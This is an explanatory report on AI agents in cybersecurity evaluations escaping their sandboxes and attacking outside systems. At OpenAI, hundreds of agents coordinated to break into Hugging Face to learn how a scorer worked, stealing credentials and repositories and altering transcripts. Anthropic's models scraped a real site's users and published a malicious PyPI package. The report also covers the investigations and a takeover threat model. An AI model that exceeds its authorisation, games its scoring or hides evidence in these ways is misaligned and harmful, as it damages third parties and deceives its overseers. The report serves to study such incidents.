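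The agents' route to the internet through the package server was awkward, and on 9 July they found a better one. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was running a CyberGym environment on Modal's machines. Early that morning, an agent posted instructions for getting into the environment. Agents were running code there by 08:30, and by the evening two of them had full control of the customer's container. They later ran much of the attack on Hugging Face from it.

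Meanwhile, inside OpenAI, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. The second tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it bypassed them through the package server.

That evening, agents also found a leaked login for a user account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Somebody had pasted the login into a public text-sharing site. Within an hour the agents were storing files in the account.

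At about 08:00 on 9 July, the agent that had started the message board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked whether anyone had a login. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, all of which allowed their holder to read and change content. METR mentions only two working logins.

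For the rest of 10 July, the agents tried both legitimate and illegitimate approaches. Some applied for access to restricted datasets, as any researcher might, and a few got it. Others tried to open new accounts. Some ran into Hugging Face's bot checks because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Up to this point, the agents had done little on Hugging Face that other OpenAI agents hadn't already done on 26 May.

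### Inside Hugging Face's servers

At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent that had found the tokens uploaded a specially built dataset. When Hugging Face's server opened the dataset to prepare a preview, it returned some of its own private files. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users. The agent could not yet run commands there, but within half an hour the credentials were on the message board. Another agent repeated the attack and shared its method, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in.

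At 16:07, an agent ran a command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. By the evening, the agents could control several servers at once, and one agent had taken full control of a production machine. The agents had also collected a key to Hugging Face's code repositories, a key to its corporate private network and a working token for its staff messaging system.

Shortly before midnight, an agent obtained a credential for the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines run as a unit. It used the credential to list about 54 clusters and to inspect one of them with the equivalent of an administrator's view. OpenAI describes this access as read-only. Early on 12 July, agents also made a change in a connected cluster, where they started a container that had wide powers over the machine it ran on. In less than 13 hours, the agents had gone from running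 one command on one server to controlling machines in several clusters.

### Fewer agents, larger losses

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including those that had been coordinating the attack. METR thinks some outside process killed them, because it saw no agents discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget together. Nobody appears to have done this to protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

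Activity fell sharply. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Day in July | Actions reconstructed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

Some of the worst losses came after the peak. On 12 July, the remaining agents gathered credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account and brought a copy back into OpenAI's research environment. They also encrypted a smaller private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face.

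Late that evening, agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's corporate private network. This got them past the network protections around the company's source code, and within two hours they had downloaded four private repositories.

On 13 July, an agent edited one private repository and proposed the edit as a code change, which set off the repository's automatic tests. The change never reached Hugging Face's products.

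Hugging Face locked the agents out that day. It also contacted Modal, which led to the agents losing the customer's container. The last action Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14. Some of the agents did not realise what had happened. One took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another concluded that its token no longer worked and reported this to the board.

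According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half of those days.

### How many agents took part

Early accounts described a single attacker. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described one agent that freed itself and got online, and Hugging Face's own timeline refers to "the agent". The mistake is understandable, because many agents were working through the same borrowed container and Hugging Face could not see the message board.

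METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The raw copy of the board contains far more entries, about 1.2 million, because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to send it.

The 1,200 agents that used the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. METR counted 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to grow rapidly, and more than 90% of them joined quickly.

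These numbers are probably close to complete. METR looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Its account of what those agents did is less reliable. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that they had sometimes misled it.

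About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how likely each model was to attack, because METR did not report how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. Of the transcripts METR received of agents that had interacted with the board, about 10% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol also made up 10% of the board's users, its agents were less likely to join the attack than the internal model's, or perhaps more of them had finished before it began.

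GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in was not trivial, although the internal research model drove it, as OpenAI says. One Sol agent got a Hugging Face production server to run its code, though the server's limited permissions stopped it from going much further. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. All three ran with reduced safeguards and without cyber classifiers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the product would do for a customer, but it does show that a model already on sale was capable of these actions.

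### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face first described the damage on 16 July, when it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave more detail on 27 July, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces that report's summary. OpenAI published its own list a month later.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
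| Servers | Code running on its dataset-processing servers | Code running on 41 production workers, and full control of at least one production machine |
| Clusters | Movement into several internal clusters | Administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, and a container with wide powers in another |
| Credentials | Several service credentials, plus cloud and cluster credentials | Credentials for the private network, clouds, code repositories, databases and staff messaging |
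| Users' data | Five datasets, and technical records of dataset searches | Rows from private datasets, and private archives |
| Source code | The agents reached its source-control systems | Four private repositories downloaded, one of them edited |

A worker, in the first row, is one of the many separate server instances that process users' datasets.

The two accounts are fairly consistent but differ in emphasis. Hugging Face stresses how little of its users' content the agents touched. The five datasets had names and files that suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and the company found no effect on any other customer's models, datasets or programs. This is good evidence that the agents were looking for something specific, since an ordinary thief with the same access could have taken much more.

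Dubach points out, however, that the figure of five datasets covers only customer content. It leaves out the internal database, the clusters, the source code and the credentials. The credentials matter most because someone holding them could have done much more than the agents did. OpenAI reports that agents accessed Hugging Face's staff messaging platform, but does not say what they read there.

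Hugging Face's first notice reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets. It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's account, which describes agents using public datasets on the site to store and pass around stolen material, including one dataset that a run "repurposed". OpenAI does not say who owned that dataset. If the agents had created these datasets themselves, using other people's logins, Hugging Face may not have counted this as tampering.

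The two companies' accounts are also not fully independent. OpenAI helped Hugging Face with its post-mortem, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. But Hugging Face had its own server records and the logs it recovered from the Modal container, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's systems.

The break-in did no lasting damage to Hugging Face's products, but the company's staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. As a precaution, the company also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

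### Modal, Organization 1 and other accounts

Modal said the agents had not breached its platform or the barriers between its customers. Akshat Bubna, its chief technology officer, told Reuters in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

OpenAI agrees, but this only establishes who was responsible for the opening. The customer was still an outside party, and the agents took over its machine. The customer had offered the public a way to run code for a benchmark, and the agents used that to gain full control of the container and attack a third company. They also used exposed logins to call other services from the container, and later connected the container to Hugging Face's private network.

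From 9 to 13 July, agents used the account at Organization 1 mainly to store stolen credentials, responses from Hugging Face's systems and material for further attacks. OpenAI found no sign that they had affected Organization 1 beyond this one user's account. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also used the leaked login to add a label to an existing repository.

In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI says played no part in compromising Hugging Face. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had accessed in other evaluations. The update did not name the services, and OpenAI said it was still notifying their owners.

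The agents also used many free web tools, such as text-sharing sites and services that take screenshots of web pages. OpenAI found no break-in at any of these. Most were working as they normally do for any visitor, although their operators would probably not have welcomed this use.

### The actions against OpenAI

Agents also attacked OpenAI, which was testing them. On 13 July, they used files they had placed in the Organization 1 account to regain administrator control of OpenAI's package server. This happened a few hours before the last attacker action that Hugging Face recorded. OpenAI includes this attack in its account of the Hugging Face intrusion and discusses two other sets of actions separately.

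The first began on 9 July, when agents in one run tried to replace OpenAI's stored copy of a CyberGym practice target with a version they controlled. If the run's own target had then started from that version, the agents could have run any code on it and passed the task. The agents did replace the stored copy, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test had loaded their version.

The more serious actions took place on 19 July, six days after the lockout at Hugging Face. OpenAI still had not linked its agents to that break-in, and ExploitGym was still running. Agents broke out of a container on the package server, took full control of the host machine and moved through connected systems.

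In a separate run the same day, agents found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. These agents ran on a different unreleased model. It belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's planned next model, but had different later training. The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore not the only models that tended to attack the infrastructure.

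The agents gained extensive access to OpenAI's research systems that day. They read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. They got administrator rights over a cluster and created public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet. Within the evaluation, an agent took over the connections that other agents were using to reach a practice target.

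At 17:34, after several hours of this, agents captured a flag by solving the task as ExploitGym's designers had intended. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting the runs down. During the cleanup, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI keeps these actions separate because, it says, they did not contribute to the events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face. It describes them partly for completeness and partly because the activity on 19 July set off the alert that started its investigation. That claim is hard to dispute for 19 July, when the break-in was already over. For the attempt on 9 July, it depends on OpenAI's own reconstruction, since METR's investigation did not cover the company's compromised infrastructure.

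The second attack was on OpenAI's own systems rather than an outsider's, but it was partly connected to the first. The agents that tried to swap the practice target used the same Organization 1 account as those that attacked Hugging Face. The agents that made themselves administrators on 19 July used keys left over from the earlier attack. OpenAI's failure to discover the first attack made part of the second one easier.

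For several days, neither company knew that their problems were connected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and both companies had come across the same Organization 1 account.

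On 21 July, OpenAI publicly called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

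## What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out

OpenAI's July statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, said the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and looked for secret information that would help them cheat. Three outside investigators later studied the agents' reasoning and concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By the time of the attack, agents on the message board already had a way to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way.

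### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether separate agents worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

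The original plan was a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI then gave them about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. During that visit, they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI checked and put the figure at about 30%. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

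OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts because they contained signs of intrusion, so they didn't reliably show what else the agents had been doing. With the larger set, the investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and reconstruct the projects that led to the attack.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn people, and rate each passage it found from 1 to 5. They then read selected passages themselves. The analysis agents' write-ups alone came to well over a thousand pages.

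METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a deliberately bland description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first write-up made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. A bias like this would tend to make the agents' motives look better than they were. It matters less for simpler facts, such as whether the agents had the flags.

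### Why the flag was not enough

Under their instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used any other approach. Forlini notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report.

Within an hour of the main board's creation on 8 July, an agent suggested that the flags could be derived from public information, without attacking the targets. Another agent later compared a flag derived this way with the real flag from its own target, and they matched. In *Brief independent investigation*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

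The agents did not expect a derived flag to pass. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and some had read the public code. They assumed that OpenAI also used the benchmark's second scoring stage, in which an AI model reads the transcript to check how the agent got the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its derived flag, because they expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in the transcript and fail the run. Many agents therefore became interested in altering their transcripts, nearly always to fool this imagined scorer rather than people. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it studied.

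OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the derived flag, so the days spent trying to fool the scorer gained the agents nothing. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame". Metagaming is its term for a model trying to raise its reward by reasoning about how its developers train or test it.

The agents' mistake was reasonable. Their instructions included a warning that agreed with a published description of the scoring, and they had no way to know that OpenAI had left out the second stage. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader said that the agents had confabulated the strict scorer, but withdrew the word after another pointed out that the public code does penalise agents that first see the flag by an unintended route.

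A different reader asked why no agent had submitted a derived flag to see what happened. An agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not see the result or tell the others. Some agents tried to get around this by arranging for information to reach the board after they had submitted. Most of these attempts failed. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but not how the scorer evaluated a submission. METR ran out of time to find out how the most ambitious attempt ended.

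### From the scorer to Hugging Face

Hugging Face seemed useful to the agents because its users had stored records of other models attempting similar tests, which the agents hoped would show how the scorer worked. METR estimates that projects to fool the evaluation made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files were about Hugging Face.

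One agent, a key coordinator of these projects, had the more ambitious hope of replacing the agents' targets with easier ones. It thought Hugging Face's machines might help run the ExploitGym targets, which would make this possible. It recognised that such a connection was unlikely, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it assigned found none.

To find out why the others joined, METR had its analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents from the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

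| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the practice target reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

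The analysis agents also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60% it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' attempts.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two main motives were often hard to separate. The sample also leaves out the agents that had searched for Hugging Face logins in the preceding days, and their reasons may have differed. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. For example, the agent that first ran a command on a Hugging Face server hoped other agents' hidden logs might contain something new, and reasoned that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

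### How far OpenAI's account conflicts

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that before the investigation she too had thought the agents were after answer keys. OpenAI still gave that explanation in August. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and the post the company published the same day calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident.

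Further down in that post, however, OpenAI reports that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI therefore agrees with METR on the central fact. METR and Redwood told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

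Part of the disagreement comes from the word "solution", which can mean either the flag or a working attack that uses the specified flaw. An agent that had derived its flag could still want a working attack, because it thought the scorer would check for one. So the finding that 89 agents in METR's sample were interested in solutions or past attempts is consistent with the finding that 97 were interested in the scorer. OpenAI is right that agents were looking for solutions, but its summary gives the impression that they lacked the answers, when most had the answer and didn't think they could use it.

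The remaining dispute is about which motive mattered more. METR's figures of 60% and 30% favour the motive involving the scorer, but they rest on labels that nobody checked carefully. More indirect evidence also favours it, because many of the agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, and an agent that believes this has little reason to search for a working attack.

OpenAI's figures confirm that most of the tasks agents discussed were ones on which models had got stuck. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. That makes an unsolved task more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved:

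(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This fits both explanations, since a stuck agent might look for a working attack or for a way past the scorer. Either way, the agents were trying to raise their scores, so the break-in counts as reward hacking. But the difference matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off public websites would do little to deter an agent trying to find out how it will be scored.

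### Giving up a run for the group

The agent that founded the main board was running low on budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became a key coordinator of the scoring projects. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

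Several projects needed an agent to risk its own task by trying something that might break its practice target or end its run, so that the others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

One agent promised to take part in such a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent argued that the first agent was already poisoned, so it had nothing to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote in its chain of thought that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead, and it apparently did. In an earlier case, an agent announced a risky experiment and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment and the others never heard from it again. Within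 about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Cotra was surprised by what she calls "peer altruism" among the agents. Their sacrifices are weaker evidence of it than they first appear, because many of the volunteers thought their own runs had already failed. One with a very large budget left reasoned that the sacrifice was "rational" because its own prospects were probably near zero. Ordinary sharing is better evidence. Agents posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Yet only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Cooperation kept the board going, but most agents also expected to gain something from Hugging Face.

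One researcher suggested to the investigators that agents might have treated messages on the board as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases. Checking this explanation was beyond the investigation's scope.

The agents did not always cooperate well. By convention, any agent could veto a risky plan, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer had ignored requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's work.

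### Joining, hesitating and refusing

METR looked for signs that the agents knew they were going beyond the task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. The investigators found no agents that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

This rarely stopped them, and more than 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack took off soon joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

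Some agents objected to particular actions but still took part in the break-in. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, though it went on using other stolen logins. Another wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset from a hijacked account and asked the board for consent. The agent that vetoed the email, because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), had itself found the Hugging Face tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset.

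METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all. It worked out that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets and decided to stay away from them. OpenAI quotes at least two agents that declined, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". It also says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how many agents refused in total. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents on the board did not join quickly, but some of them may have run out of budget or been busy with other work rather than refusing.

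No agent reported the attack to a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered warning anyone. Some of these agents decided it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent raised an urgent alarm about an exposed private key, but posted it to the message board.

### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed details of how it had trained the internal research model and how large the agents' budgets were. The investigators' private version had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them word for word, so METR paraphrased the rest.

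Several readers in the LessWrong discussion objected to these terms. One complained that the team was too small, that it could not investigate the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself, and that it had to study the incident using a model that was involved in it. This reader argued that the method would have failed completely if the models really had been conspiring. Another said the report could not be called independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR back. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law require this for serious incidents.

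A third objection was that the investigators needed to see what had happened before 26 June, the first day in scope, because agents were already coordinating through a board that day. This is a fair point about how the behaviour started, but it matters less for the motive behind the attack, because OpenAI had wiped that board before the July tests began.

METR had addressed some of these concerns in the report. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it, and that the company had been forthcoming and had invited the team back twice. METR also acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

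That admission is a good reason to read the report's wording carefully. The finding about motive is less suspect, since it goes against OpenAI's summary and OpenAI's post confirms the main fact behind it. The terms weakened the report more by restricting what the investigators could study. They could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not rerun the internal research model under different conditions, such as with a known scoring rule, so their evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote and did.

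OpenAI's technical report has little of this kind of evidence. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises it for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. OpenAI's accompanying post does quote the agents, but only briefly. The commentary also argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

### Rare coincidence or warning

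In the technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

None of these conditions was rare at OpenAI that summer. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI had deliberately trained the internal research model to be persistent. Agents had already improvised message boards in May, and on 8 July one group started a board about five hours before another agent, which didn't know about it, started the main one. The combination was unexpected, but the same conditions would probably have produced it again.

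OpenAI has better evidence that its products are less likely to behave this way. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. That is reassuring for customers, but the attack came from a research test without those protections.

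Cotra takes a much more pessimistic view, which she stresses is her own and not METR's. Six months earlier, she writes, a typical publicly documented reward hack involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on general ways to defeat the scoring. Compared with those earlier cases, she felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

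The figure is an impression of distance, not a probability. Readers asked her how a takeover would happen, and on 30 August she replied that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She expects leading models to be capable of this within about six months. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of its AI development, and eventually of the systems that governments and armies rely on. Defense One (2026) quotes a shorter version of her warning, that another such jump "could put us in very dangerous territory".

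The weakest step in this argument is the first, because it requires a change in what the agents are trying to do. In July they were trying to pass a test. They made little effort to hide from people, and METR saw no plan by the agents to keep operating after the test ended. Cotra concedes that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but replies that they easily could have been if they had needed to get past human investigators instead of a scorer. She adds that a group that hid its tracks better might leave no such clear warning. One reader of her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, and suggested that communication and concealment would be useful anyway to a system trying very hard to complete its task. Even so, a system with no hidden goal could cause serious harm through the same behavior.

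OpenAI and Cotra agree more than the two quotations suggest. In its post, OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models make a loss of control possible. They differ more on whether the July attack was an exception or part of a trend. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. Testing how the internal research model behaves when given signs that people will check its work would help to settle the question, but OpenAI has restricted access to it.

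## Capture-the-flag tests wrongly left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break software to get out of their sandbox. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), this wasn't necessary in tests built by Irregular, a startup that leading AI labs trust to evaluate their newest systems. Someone had mistakenly left the sandbox connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used the connection to break into outside systems. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

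Anthropic's cases are the best documented. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents involving six runs. In September, Anthropic published a longer report that added a fourth incident and revised parts of the first account.

### The shared fault

Before releasing a model, AI companies hire Irregular to measure how well it can hack. For this, Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations or more within two or three days, according to its August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

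In all four Anthropic incidents, the model had a capture-the-flag task set in a fictional scenario. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the model could reach the open internet from the test machines. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said that neither company had known about it until late July.

Irregular has not explained exactly what went wrong. It argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. It also plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's setup. That plan suggests the two companies may have had different ideas of what the environment allowed, although both describe the access as unintended.

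The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. A model that came across an unfamiliar machine therefore had no rule against attacking it, and had reason to think the machine was part of the exercise because the prompt had ruled out internet access. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

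As in most hacking tests, the models ran without cyber classifiers, though they had been through their normal safety training. Each worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. They got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, and none found a complex new flaw.

### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user, which was the flag. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name.

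Irregular had invented the name. It says it normally checks such names against existing companies and websites, but missed this one because the real domain was not widely known. It also says that the instructions gave the practice target's internal network addresses, so Opus 4.7 had some evidence that a public website was not its target.

Over the next hundred or so actions, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, 433 by its own count. It read user data, found secret keys, copied users' chat histories and deleted a user account. Anthropic doesn't explain why the model deleted the account, which wouldn't obviously help it find a user's name. The attack ended when the site's server stopped responding.

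When Opus 4.7 found the site, it wrote in its chain of thought that the site was real, and it later noted that the people in the database were real users. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from its test machine. The same thing happened in three other runs. In all four, the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason.

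The model also found that the site already had users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

### A harmful package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a different fictional company. It reached the internet after about 30 actions, using credentials it had found within the task. It also found a document telling the company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No such package existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful one under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it.

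Anthropic isn't sure whether the task's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. If they did, the model used the intended method, but on the real internet instead of in the test environment. That possibility makes this case harder to classify as reward hacking than one where an agent ignores an explicit rule.

The obstacle was getting a PyPI account. The model needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, but that failed too. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, and it published the package about 1,400 actions into the run.

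The package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware, so most probably suffered little harm. But one company's scanner exposed its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. When the model published the package, it did not know the company existed.

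PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Until then anyone could have installed it, so PyPI's speed did much to limit the damage. Mythos 5 published three versions in all and was preparing another harmful package when its session timed out.

Early on, the model noticed the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the scene was staged, because it didn't recognise the organisations that certified its connections as secure and took the 2026 date on the systems as further proof. The organisations were genuine and the date was correct. When the security scanners later began to install the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

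### A target that switched itself off

Anthropic's internal research model, which is unreleased and about as capable as Mythos 5, was still working on its task as intended when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours.

While looking for the missing machine, the model ended up on the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it tried hard to find out where it was, running a series of checks and writing about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, roughly the length of a short book. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

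The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets for the flag. It concluded that the machines near its old target had been set up for other contestants, which would have made them legitimate targets, and it attacked several. It used passwords and access tokens to get into one that belonged to a real company, then downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the machine remotely.

More than 450 actions after it began attacking these machines, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped without being told to. In July, Anthropic presented this as encouraging because the model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on realising that its target was real. Later re-runs suggested that it had stopped partly by luck.

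### A test the model could not quit

The earliest known incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on another challenge in the same Irregular environment. Anthropic found this incident last because its July search had missed the transcript.

The model made its task impossible by accidentally giving the target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which left it unable to reach the target. It recognised the problem and tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but the command didn't work because Anthropic had set up its evaluation software incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

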